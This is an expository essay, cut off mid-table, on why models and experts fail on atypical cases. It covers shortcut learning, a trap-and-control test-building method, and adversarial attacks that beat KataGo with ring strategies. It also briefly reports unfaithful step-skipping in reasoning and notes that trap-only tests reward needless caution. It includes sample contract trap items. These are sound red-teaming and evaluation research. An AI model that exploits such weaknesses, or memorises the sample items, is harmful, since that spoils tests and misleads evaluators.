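Suppose a model learns from 1,000 past cases to diagnose which of two equally common diseases a patient has. A blood test indicates the right disease in 970 cases. In the other 30, the patient takes a drug that reverses the result. The default response is to trust the test, and the decisive cue for overriding it is that the patient takes the drug.

At first, the model gives each disease a probability of about 50%. Training measures the model's error on each case as −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the total error. Each case pulls on the model's answer with a strength of 1 − p, so a case has little effect once p is close to 1. When every p is 0.5, the 970 ordinary cases pull toward relying on the test with a total strength of 485, and the 30 exceptions pull against it with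 a total strength of 15.

The model therefore soon learns to trust the test. When it gives a probability of 97% to whichever disease the test indicates, the ordinary cases and the exceptions pull equally hard:

970 × 0.03 = 30 × 0.97 = 29.1

A model trained only on the test result would stop learning at this point, where it gets 97% of the cases right and its average error has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13.

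Most of the remaining error comes from the 30 exceptions. A model that also has information about the drug can reduce this error either by learning what the drug does or by memorizing the 30 patients. Either would give it a perfect score on the training cases, but only learning what the drug does would help with new patients. If training stops early or the model is small, it may do neither.

On a test with the same mix of cases, a model that ignores the drug still scores about 97%, close to the 100% scored by a model that accounts for it correctly. A test of 100 questions would have three exceptions on average, and about one such test in 20 would have none.

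The model also stops learning much from the 970 ordinary cases once it can use the test result to get them right. These cases may contain other signs of the disease that would be useful when the test misleads, but by then they change the model only slightly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this gradient starvation, after the gradient, the calculation of how to adjust the model. The paper considers a category in which every member has one feature and only some have a second. A network trained on such data won't confidently recognize a new member that has only the second feature, even if nothing outside the category has it.

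*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory further, though its proofs cover only very wide networks that sort inputs into two classes. It also points out that starvation can be useful when new cases resemble the training data, because a model that ignores weaker features is less likely to learn accidental details of that data.

Exceptions that make up a small share of the data may still be numerous. A training set a million times larger with the same mix would contain 30 million of them, and a large model may be able to learn the rule behind them. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added tasks to the training data at different frequencies. Models learned the common tasks first, but larger models learned rare tasks much better than smaller ones, including how to solve new examples. Models learned a task less well when there were long gaps between its examples, even when its overall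 frequency stayed the same.

*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026), whose title states its main finding, separates the effect of how many exceptions a model sees from the effect of how rare they are relative to the common case. It studies models that watch a short video showing which rule applies, then predict how objects will move. The rare rule always made up 5% of the training, while the common rule was equally frequent, four times as frequent or 16 times as frequent (80% of the training). The models therefore had the same amount of practice with the rare rule in each condition, and only their practice with the common rule varied.

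### Shortcuts and tied scores

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many failures of this general kind. It defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, a program that recognized cows in ordinary photographs failed when the cows weren't on grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognizing which hospital had taken them, sometimes from a metal marker on the image. It did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

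In one simple example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or the location. It used the location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Nothing in the training pictures favored shape over the other two cues, although a person would expect the network to use it.

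In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models in the same way on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. The models got similar scores on an ordinary test but behaved differently on stress tests, which probed specific weaknesses. The researchers found this in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well but differ in other ways.

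Misleading training data should give every well-trained model the same fault. In one set of skin photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around spots they thought were cancerous, and a model needs to use the ink to get the best possible score on similar photographs. If the training is merely underspecified, meaning that models that work differently can score equally well, the fault can differ from model to model.

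The blood test falls between these two situations. Accounting for the drug improves the score by only three points. If the training data had contained no exceptions, a model that accounted for the drug and one that didn't would both have scored 100%.

Recent experiments show that shortcuts still form. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained AI agents to answer factual questions with a search tool and math problems with Python code. When an irrelevant marker accompanied factual questions in training, the agents later made many needless searches on math problems with the same marker. When the marker accompanied math problems instead, it led to almost no needless use of Python on most factual questions. The agents had improved steadily on factual questions but hardly at all on math, so shortcuts may form only on tasks the model is learning.

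There is also recent evidence of underspecification, though in very small models. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained models on identical data with different random seeds and predicted each model's failures from its internal representations of concepts. A model's own representations predicted its failures better than the other models' representations did.

### Common answers and rare ones

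Familiarity with an answer can also produce a default response. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a program trained to predict the next word would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They gave GPT-4 messages in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

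GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common online as those that shift by 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31.

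A year later, the same researchers tested an early reasoning model, o1-preview (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). They report that it did about as well on the rare versions of five tasks as on the common ones. For example, it correctly made acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, and from the first letters 100% of the time. But it wrote far more reasoning for the second letters, and its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

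These models are old, but word frequency still affects newer ones. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text, could judge the grammar of sentences containing rare words. On one pattern, involving words like "himself", six models averaged 90.5% accuracy with common words and 72.6% with very rare ones. On another pattern, accuracy was lower with rare words than with common ones (76.1% versus 88.5%) when the researchers asked for a yes or no answer, but slightly higher when they compared the probabilities the models gave to the correct and incorrect sentences. The models may therefore have some grammatical knowledge that they don't use when asked directly.

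Frequency helps explain brittleness when a more common answer replaces the right one, as in the sentence about the apocalypse.

### Six causes compared

The table rates how well the evidence supports six possible causes of brittleness.

| Possible cause | Evidence in people | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|
| Experience dominated by typical cases | Strong for short practice, indirect for whole careers | Strong in small models, indirect in commercial ones |
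| One cue triggers a default response | Strong | Strong, but with less effect on some reasoning models |
| Knowing a variant but not thinking of it | Strong | Moderate |
| Explaining away contrary evidence | Moderate, from a few detailed transcripts | Weak, because it relies on written reasoning |
| A wrong causal model from teaching material | Moderate in students, weak in experts | Almost none |
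| Memorized items | Weak | Moderate |

The main evidence for the first cause in people comes from Luchins's water jar experiments, because he controlled what people practiced. Doctors miss strokes much more often in patients with dizziness than in patients with weakness. The first cause could explain this, but dizziness is also a less reliable sign of stroke. In models, researchers can test the first cause directly by varying the mix of training data, though usually not in commercial models, whose developers seldom publish that data.

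The evidence that a single cue can trigger a default response is equally direct for people and models. Moving one bishop let chess masters find a checkmate they had missed. Replacing a lamp with a couch in a question reverses the right answer, and several models then get it wrong. Geirhos and colleagues note that animals that have learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fail to learn a second signal that predicts it just as well. This resembles gradient starvation, though it doesn't show that animals learn by the same procedure as neural networks.

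People can know something useful without thinking of it. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes how Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumor with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Some people had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads at the same time. In one experiment, only three of the 15 people who had read the story solved the problem without a hint. In two others, where the researchers told people to use the story, 76% and 100% solved it at least partly.

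These figures come from separate experiments, so the effect of the hint is uncertain. The nearest result in models comes from the car-wash question, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually got right once Jo told it to describe the situation first. Without control questions, though, the improvement could just reflect caution.

Most of the evidence that people explain away contrary findings comes from the heart study, though GPT-5 sometimes did something similar in its written reasoning on *MedEinst*. In both cases, the explanation may have come after the decision, in which case it didn't cause the mistake.

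The possible influence of teaching material is the least understood of the six causes. The evidence in people comes mainly from the textbook error in the heart study and the comparison of muscles to a rowing crew. Models also learn from textbooks, so they could pick up the same errors, but none of the medical tests traced a model's mistake to a particular text. Researchers could test for this influence by training small models on two versions of a textbook, one with the error corrected.

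The altered riddles are the main evidence about memorized items in models, and there is no comparable test of people who know the original riddles by heart. The smothered mate in chess is also memorized in a loose sense, but players remember a pattern that can occur in many positions.

### Where the likeness fails

A model can memorize far more exact text than a person can, including public test questions. According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that models did better on public math benchmarks than on equivalent private questions. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the training examples.

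Geirhos and colleagues compare models that use shortcuts to students who learn a chapter by heart and then do well on a multiple-choice exam. Educational researchers call this kind of rote learning "surface learning", and essay questions tend to expose it.

Reasoning mode has no close human counterpart. Turning it on can make a large difference to the same model's accuracy. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting the letters in words. The models were right 80.3% of the time with no reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. The improvement came from made-up words, whose letter counts the models could not have memorized. Extra time often helps people less. The chess masters who missed the shorter checkmate had no time limit but soon gave up.

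Counting letters is a simple procedure, however, and writing out the steps doesn't always keep a model from taking a shortcut. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small models to calculate expressions such as (a − b) × c one step at a time. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, so a model can skip the subtraction. The models relied more on skipping steps when such a shortcut was available, even though their training examples showed every step. Skipping the subtraction does no harm when c is 0, but a model that skips a step may miss a decisive cue that only that step would have revealed.

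People and models also differ in how widely they share errors. Everyone who uses a model relies on the same internal numbers, while two doctors have at least seen different patients. Separate models can share errors too. On *MedEinst*, models of all kinds did badly on the same diseases, including pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions such as anxiety and flu. Qwen3-32B alone got both cases in a pair right 11.9% of the time, while two systems that combined several instances of it, one through debate, did so 10.3% and 8.1% of the time.

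The work of D'Amour and colleagues suggests a way to interpret shared errors. If models trained separately on similar data all fail on the same cases, the data may favor a misleading cue. If they fail on different cases, several rules probably fit the data. But ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys could also cause shared failures, so someone has to check both first. Doctors who learned from the same teachers and textbooks may also share errors.

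Finally, people have limits of time, attention and memory that models don't share in the same form. Fatigue or time pressure may explain some of the physicians' mistakes on mARC. Fascendini and colleagues suggest that people tend to read riddles literally because it takes less effort than inventing another interpretation. Models don't get tired, but they can lose information when their setup discards earlier reasoning, as happened on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

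A model in training usually gets feedback on every answer, but a doctor often doesn't. Poor feedback therefore explains some human errors well, but it is a weaker explanation for model errors unless the feedback the model gets is wrong.

### AI as a collection of narrow experts

Kilov argues that people and models are alike in a deeper way. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few general ideas to many problems. Their example is the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electric force and sound. They think even a machine with many separate skills would lack this kind of intelligence.

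Kilov replies that most human thinking would fail the same test. People rarely notice useful analogies without help, as the tumor problem showed, and experts mostly rely on a large store of patterns from their own field. When experts seem flexible, it is usually because they have already met many variations. He argues that since we call such people intelligent, we should also call an "archipelago of experts" intelligent, meaning a system of millions of narrow skills with few connections between them. He thinks current language models already resemble such a system.

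The argument is reasonable as a point about consistency, since someone who counts a narrow human skill as intelligence needs a reason to exclude a similar skill in a machine. But whether a system counts as intelligent is a separate question from why it fails, and Kilov's evidence on failure is less convincing. He writes that less experienced chess players found the better solution that experts missed, but the 2008 experiments he cites found no such advantage.

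A store of separate memories also can't easily explain some of the evidence on models. Larger models learned to solve new examples of rare tasks, and reasoning models counted the letters in words that didn't exist. A collection of small general procedures might explain both results.

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) proposes a more specific shared cause, "transitive expert error", in which experts meet a problem that looks like one from their own field but works differently. They apply the wrong causal model and stay confident because the problem feels familiar. Thinking carefully doesn't help, since they are still using the wrong model. Mars uses the 2008 financial crisis as an example, arguing that people trained in physics treated markets like physical systems. Unlike particles, traders change their behavior in response to the models that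 describe them.

Mars sees the same error in "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks. A question about how "the net" handles "load" might go to a network suited to computing even if it is about something else. Sometimes none of the networks is suitable, but the router still has to choose.

This hypothesis is interesting, but Mars reports no new experiments and describes the AI examples as theoretical illustrations. Calling the smaller networks "experts" is justified only if someone shows that they divide the work by subject. Mars also overstates the evidence by saying that experts reliably do worse than novices on such problems. Bridge experts, for example, still beat novices when the rules were changed. The account of careful thought does fit one doctor in the heart study, who compared all three possible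 diagnoses and still chose the wrong one.

### Similar errors with different causes

Geirhos and colleagues warn against the "same strategy assumption", the idea that a machine that performs like a person must be solving the problem in the same way. Their example is rats that seemed to tell colors apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. The warning also applies to mistakes. Asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, a person and a model may both say "walk", but this doesn't show that the short distance affected them in the same way.

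*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) describes computer simulations of how learners come to use verbs. One learner stored only individual examples but behaved as if it had started with a general rule, because it had seen the rare verbs so few times that its estimates for them stayed close to the average for all verbs. An observer who saw only its behavior could easily have concluded that it was overapplying a rule.

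Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that a network can imitate people's answers, mistakes included, without working as people do. In their view, a theory of the mind should explain why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A list of memorized sentences could reproduce this behavior without explaining it.

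An earlier study presented a small network as matching human ability to combine new words. Its training included made-up words that each meant repeating something a specific number of times, from two to eight. A later study found that the network could not learn a word for repeating something nine times, or even once. When the researchers left words for four repetitions out of the training, it could not reliably learn one of those either, although it had practiced with three and five.

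This is good evidence that the network depended on exactly what it was trained on. It is weaker evidence about current language models, which are far larger and trained on much more varied data. Goodale and Mascarenhas also didn't give people the new tests. They expect people would easily fill in the missing four, which seems likely, but the earlier human results can't confirm it.

The blood-test example suggests a fairer way to look for a shared cause. Researchers could teach people and small models about invented diseases using the same 1,000 cases, 30 of them exceptions, then repeat this with new learners and 100 or 300 exceptions. If learning mostly from typical cases causes the errors in both groups, both should make fewer errors as exceptions become more common. The researchers would then tell all the learners what the drug does. Learners who still trusted the test for new patients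 taking the drug would be failing to use knowledge they had.

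## How to construct cases that expose brittleness

Researchers who invent a disease also decide which patients are exceptions, so they know which cases are likely to mislead. In a real field, they have to find out which answer people give by default, when that answer is wrong, and which detail should change it. Research on experts suggests a method that should work for both people and models.

### Seven steps

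1. Name the default response and describe the cases in which it is right. If there are no such cases, the answer is just a mistake, and nobody would have learned to give it out of habit. Experts may find it hard to list their own defaults, so it helps to ask about particular cases. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe interviews in which senior professionals discussed specific answers written by AI. The interviewers asked which cues their judgments depended on and what would have changed them.

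2. List the competitor set with a specialist before anyone takes the test, as the researchers did in the heart study. Next to each wrong answer, write down the fact that rules it out. The list should contain at least one tempting mistake besides the default response. Otherwise, a test-taker who guesses wrong will look like one who fell into the trap.

3. Identify the decisive cue. Ideally this is a single fact, and changing it makes the default response right again. Written rules are a good place to look, because they often state their own exceptions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, collected rules and exceptions from 24 documents on professional conduct in medicine, law, finance and national security. For example, doctors normally have to tell patients the truth, but medical guidance lets them withhold something if they judge that hearing it would seriously harm the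 patient. Documents leave out exceptions that experts know only from experience, so interviews are still worthwhile.

4. Write or select the control and the trap. They should differ in the decisive cue and as little else as possible. Record the wrong answer you expect on the trap before you see any results.

5. Check separately that the test-taker knows the necessary facts. Ask people about these facts after the main cases, and ask a model in a new session, so that the questions don't act as hints. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) shows why this matters. When tax cases contained contradictory facts, the strongest of six recent models gave the answer to the version without the contradiction and no sign that anything was wrong. When the researchers asked the same models to check the cases instead of solving them, the models reported the conflict. (A request to check is itself a hint, so it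 shows what a model can detect, which may be more than it would detect unprompted.)

6. Have independent experts solve both cases without the answer key. Each expert should see only one case from a pair, since anyone who compares the two can spot the edit.

7. Keep the items unpublished, so that models can't memorize them. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards and methods but not their questions. Testers can still let outsiders check their work by publishing a few sample pairs and having outside specialists review the rest in confidence. Sending an item to a company's model also gives the company a copy, so testers should find out whether it may use the copy for training.

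### An illustration with a late notice

Suppose a tester wants to know whether people and models apply an exception in a contract or stop at the usual deadline. This example is an invented illustration, and nobody has tried it on people or models. The contract contains these two clauses:

> 4. This contract runs from January 1 to December 31, 2027. It then renews once, for one year, unless the customer gives the supplier written notice by November 30, 2027.
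>
> 11. If the supplier raises the monthly fee during 2027, the customer may give the notice in clause 4 at any time up to December 31, 2027.

The control case reads:

> A dental practice has an office-cleaning contract with these clauses. In March 2027, the supplier changed the monthly fee from $900 to $840 for the same service. On December 10, 2027, the practice gave the supplier written notice that it did not want to renew. On what date does the contract end?

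The trap case reads:

> A dental practice has an office-cleaning contract with these clauses. In March 2027, the supplier changed the monthly fee from $840 to $900 for the same service. On December 10, 2027, the practice gave the supplier written notice that it did not want to renew. On what date does the contract end?

The default response is to treat a notice that misses the usual deadline as too late. This is right in the control, where the contract renews and ends on December 31, 2028. In the trap, the decisive cue is a fee increase. Because the fee has gone up, clause 11 extends the deadline, so the notice is on time and the contract ends on December 31, 2027.

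The competitor set contains the two right answers and January 9, 2028, which is 30 days after the notice. Someone might give that date if they wrongly assumed the contract had a 30-day notice period. The expected wrong answer on the trap is December 31, 2028, probably with the explanation that the notice came ten days late.

For the knowledge check, the tester shows the clauses without the story and asks three questions:

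- What is the last day for giving notice if the supplier doesn't raise the fee?
- What is the last day if the supplier does raise it?
- Is a change from $840 to $900 an increase?

A test-taker who answers these questions correctly but still says 2028 on the trap had the necessary knowledge and didn't apply it, whereas one who gets the second question wrong has misunderstood clause 11.

Several contract lawyers would then solve the cases without the answer key. If the text lacked the words "for the same service", a lawyer might ask whether the practice had ordered extra cleaning, in which case the supplier might not have raised its fee. An objection like this is a reason to rewrite the item.

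A third version would catch people who have learned that a fee increase always lets the customer leave. In this version, the fee rises from $840 to $900, but the practice gives notice on January 3, 2028. That is too late even under clause 11, so the contract ends on December 31, 2028. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi similarly include cases where the conditions for an exception are met, unmet or close to the boundary.

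Strong models would probably solve all three versions, because the two clauses are next to each other. To make the test more realistic, the tester could put the clauses several pages apart in a full contract and mention the fee only in the invoices. The control and the trap would need the same changes, and so would the knowledge check, in case the test-taker didn't find clause 11.

### Real cases and edited cases

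Testers can get their cases by selecting real ones, editing typical ones or having a computer search for failures.

| Source | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | Realistic detail | Errors that nobody discovered, and matching controls |
| Edited typical cases | A control for every trap | Mistakes that the writer and the specialist didn't think of |
| Automated search | Can find failures that nobody expected | Weaknesses unlike the ones it finds first, and most questions that a computer can't grade |

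Real cases include details that a test writer might leave out. Goldfarb and colleagues keep real users' questions almost exactly as written, because polished questions would miss some failures. They add expert-written questions about situations that users rarely raise, and artificial questions to fill gaps and allow controlled comparisons.

But a tester who searches records for atypical cases will find only those that someone eventually recognized. If a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis and the patient recovers anyway, the record may never be corrected. Real cases also come without controls. The researchers in the heart study could choose files with misleading early signs, but they had no second file in which the same child lacked one finding. One solution is to use a real atypical case as the trap and edit its decisive cue to make the control.

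Most editing goes the other way, from a typical case to a trap. In *MedEinst*, the language model that rewrote each case had to take its new evidence from a medical database's description of the competing disease, which made it less likely to invent a symptom. The physicians who reviewed the pairs of original and rewritten cases also looked for artificial patterns that might give the traps away. Their judgments had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pairs can only test confusions between the 49 diseases in the database.

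Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote their cases from templates that don't mention a profession. In one template, a competent person chooses an option that isn't the best for them. The researchers then adapted each template to every profession whose rules covered the situation, which makes results easier to compare between professions. Of the 107 scenarios, 80 test a default rule, 24 test an exception and three are borderline.

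The 12 models tested took the appropriate action 95.9% of the time on average. If all the scenarios count equally, the models handled more than 80% of the exceptions and borderline cases correctly, even if all their mistakes were on those cases. Written exceptions may be easy for models trained on the professional codes. To find weaknesses in strong models, testers may need exceptions that are harder to look up, or cues that aren't flagged as important.

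### Automated search and the game of Go

The best-known failures found by automated search are in Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo.

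The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It began with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, but not to the numbers inside the network.

The search first found a way to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The result depended on scoring rules made for computers, so a human player might say KataGo had lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and ran the search again.

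This time the adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture it. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it. Human experts can use the same strategy to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had started some of the program's practice games from positions containing rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put another version through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and the program learned to stop it. For the third, they built a program with a vision transformer instead of the usual kind of network, in case the usual design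 caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions (December 2023 version) | A different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with ring positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
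| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped against attacks the programs had already faced. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries. Looking further ahead also helped against some new attacks. When the program examined 4,096 positions per move, it lost only 4% of games to the long ring attack. But none of the defended programs could reliably withstand an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

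Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They combined the usual layers, which focus on small areas of the board, with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts. The ring attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%, but they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The results of Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defense can look better on a fixed set like this than it would against a new adversary. All these results date from 2024 or earlier, so they may not describe today's Go programs.

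Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People see little difference between the variations and can handle them about equally well, but programs that learned to stop one did not reliably stop the next. When a search finds a failure, a tester should therefore write several new versions of it and count them all as one kind of weakness. A search that keeps returning rings may be missing other kinds.

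Go is also unusually well suited to automated search because the rules determine who won. In medicine or law, somebody has to decide whether an unexpected answer is wrong. If another model makes that decision, the search may find cases where the judging model is mistaken.

### Mistakes in design

An ambiguous trap can make a reasonable answer look brittle. Goldfarb and colleagues treat repeated disagreement between experts as a sign that their instructions need revising. When experts disagree for good reasons, they ask a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. Voting may be suitable for judging the quality of news reporting, where they tested their method, but it works badly for traps. If experts split six to four, four of them are wrong according to the answer key. It is better to leave such cases out of the score, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi do when their documents don't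 support a single answer.

Checking traps with only a few experts can also let ambiguous ones through. Suppose a case is so unclear that each expert is equally likely to choose either of two answers. It has about a 19% chance of passing if the tester requires at least four of five experts to agree with the answer key, and about a 5% chance if at least eight of ten must agree.

An edit can also make a case harder for reasons unrelated to the default response. The trap may be longer than the control, use a rarer word or require another calculation. To check for this, a tester can make an edit of the same size that leaves the answer unchanged. In the cleaning contract, the fee could fall from $900 to $870 instead of $840. If scores also dropped on that version, something about the edit other than the decisive cue would have to be responsible. The tester can also point out the cue. If experts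 still get the trap wrong after reading "Note that the fee has gone up", noticing the cue isn't the only difficulty.

Sometimes the edit changes the right answer without the tester realizing it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wanted to see whether raising the stakes affected models' decisions when the professional rule stayed the same. But some rules depend on the stakes. For example, a doctor may be allowed to break confidentiality to prevent serious harm but not minor harm. They therefore kept the low-stakes and high-stakes versions on the same side of any such threshold.

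A test made only of traps rewards needless caution, as with the car-wash questions that had no controls. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of whether models can find discrepancies in contracts, avoids this by also counting false alarms. On one kind of legal flaw, the older model Llama 3.3 missed 57.1% of the discrepancies, and 72.3% of the passages it flagged didn't match any known discrepancy. If the test had counted only missed discrepancies, the model could have improved its score by flagging more passages.

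People may also become suspicious when they notice that a test is full of traps. Mixing a few traps into many ordinary cases makes this less likely but takes more of their time. With models, the tester can instead put each case in a separate session.

Choosing questions because one model failed them can also make that model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 200 questions right. It will get about 60 wrong on one run. If the tester keeps only those 60 and reports the results of that run, the model scores 0%, but it would score about 70% on the same questions if it tried again. Another model with the same ability would also score about 70% and look much better. Testers should at least repeat the questions before treating the failures as evidence of a weakness.

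Cases that reveal a lasting weakness in one system may be a poor test of another. The program with the different network lost only 2.5% of games to the original Go adversary when examining 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary against that program, and it won 78% of games even though the program was looking much further ahead. If they had tested only the original adversary, the program could have seemed almost immune.

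It is safer to write new items based on one model's failures and give those items to every model. Goldfarb and colleagues finalize their core set before each round of testing and don't change it in response to the results. They aim to keep about 65% of the questions between rounds so that they can compare scores over time, and they update the rest as the field changes.

### A checklist of cases

A set of traps can all depend on the same kind of mistake, as the rings in Go do. The seven forms of simplification that Spiro and colleagues identified can help a tester vary the traps. The examples in the table are invented, except for the comparison of doctors and lawyers, which comes from *ContextAdapt*.

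| Simplification | Kind of case to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating irregular or changing things as regular or fixed | Something that usually stays constant changes, or two factors affect each other | A loan's interest rate changes halfway through the year |
| Relying on a single representation | The usual analogy or category is misleading | A contract calls a payment a loan, but nobody has to repay it |
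| Relying too much on general principles | Details of similar past cases matter more than the general rule | A machine part passes the standard strength calculation, but parts of this type have cracked in cold weather |
| Ignoring context | The same concept applies differently in another setting | Doctors may sometimes withhold information to protect a patient, whereas a lawyer's duty of honesty is to the court first |
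| Relying on ready-made procedures | A procedure doesn't apply, or two procedures conflict | A safety rule says to lock a door that a fire rule says to keep open |
| Keeping connected knowledge separate | The decisive cue is in another document or subject | A contract sets the notice period, but only an invoice shows the fee increase |
| Accepting somebody else's way of organizing the material | The case arrives with a misleading label or summary | A manager forwards a billing error under the heading "customer refuses to pay" |

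This list comes from studies of medical students, so it may leave out mistakes that are common among experienced professionals or models. Because the forms overlap, a tester doesn't need to decide which form a case belongs to, as long as no single kind dominates the set. Where good records of real errors exist, they are a better guide to how many cases of each kind to include.

The checklist also needs cases that lack the usual signs, since most of the medical research on atypical patients concerns these. It should also include cases with missing facts and, as a separate kind, cases with contradictory facts. In *Solving versus Verifying*, the models almost never gave the usual answer when a necessary fact was missing. A test that only removed facts would therefore have missed the strongest models' tendency to calculate an answer even when the facts contradicted each other.

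## How to score the tests and read the results

Averaging trap results with everything else can hide the failures the traps were written to expose. If a system gets 190 of 200 typical cases right and 40 of 50 atypical ones, testers should report the 95% and the 80% separately. They should also report the trap rate and the number of solved controls it is based on, because a trap rate of 20% could mean two failures in ten pairs or 40 in 200.

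Anyone planning to use the system can then reweight the two results by putting the share of atypical cases they expect into the weighted-average formula.

| Share of atypical cases in use | Reweighted score | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.3% | ±2.9 points |
| 20% | 92.0% | ±3.3 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | ±5.7 points |

The margin of error grows because the score depends increasingly on only 50 atypical cases. A referral center with many atypical patients would therefore need a test with more of these cases. Reweighting corrects only the proportion of atypical cases, so it doesn't help if the center's atypical patients are harder than the ones in the test.

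Testers should also report the score for the worst-performing group of cases, since a system that copes with misleading labels may fail whenever two rules conflict. But the worst of many small groups will often look bad by chance. If a system's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups of ten cases, there is a 72% chance that at least one group will score 60% or lower. A low score in one small group is therefore a reason to write more cases of that kind and test again.

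### What small numbers allow

The usual 95% interval for a score is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this interval is too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a system gets every case right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the system could never fail.

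They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 40 right answers out of 50, this is (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or about 67% to 89%. A system that scored 80% on these atypical cases could easily have a true accuracy of 70%.

A system with a perfect score may also fail on other cases. If it failed 5% of the time, its chance of passing 60 cases in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So no failures in 60 cases rules out failure rates much above 5%, but not 5% itself. When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that a system fails on fewer than 1% of some kind of case therefore takes about 300 cases of that kind without a failure.

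### How many pairs to write

Telling a 10% trap rate from a 20% one takes more pairs than most testers would guess. If two systems attempt separate sets of pairs, the number of solved controls needed for each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)²

which is about 200. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 solved controls each, the chance would be under a third. A system that solves 80% of its controls needs 250 pairs to reach 200 solved controls.

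Giving both systems the same pairs is more efficient. Suppose both solve the same 200 controls, and their results on the traps are as follows:

| | B avoids the trap | B repeats the control's answer |
|---|---|---|
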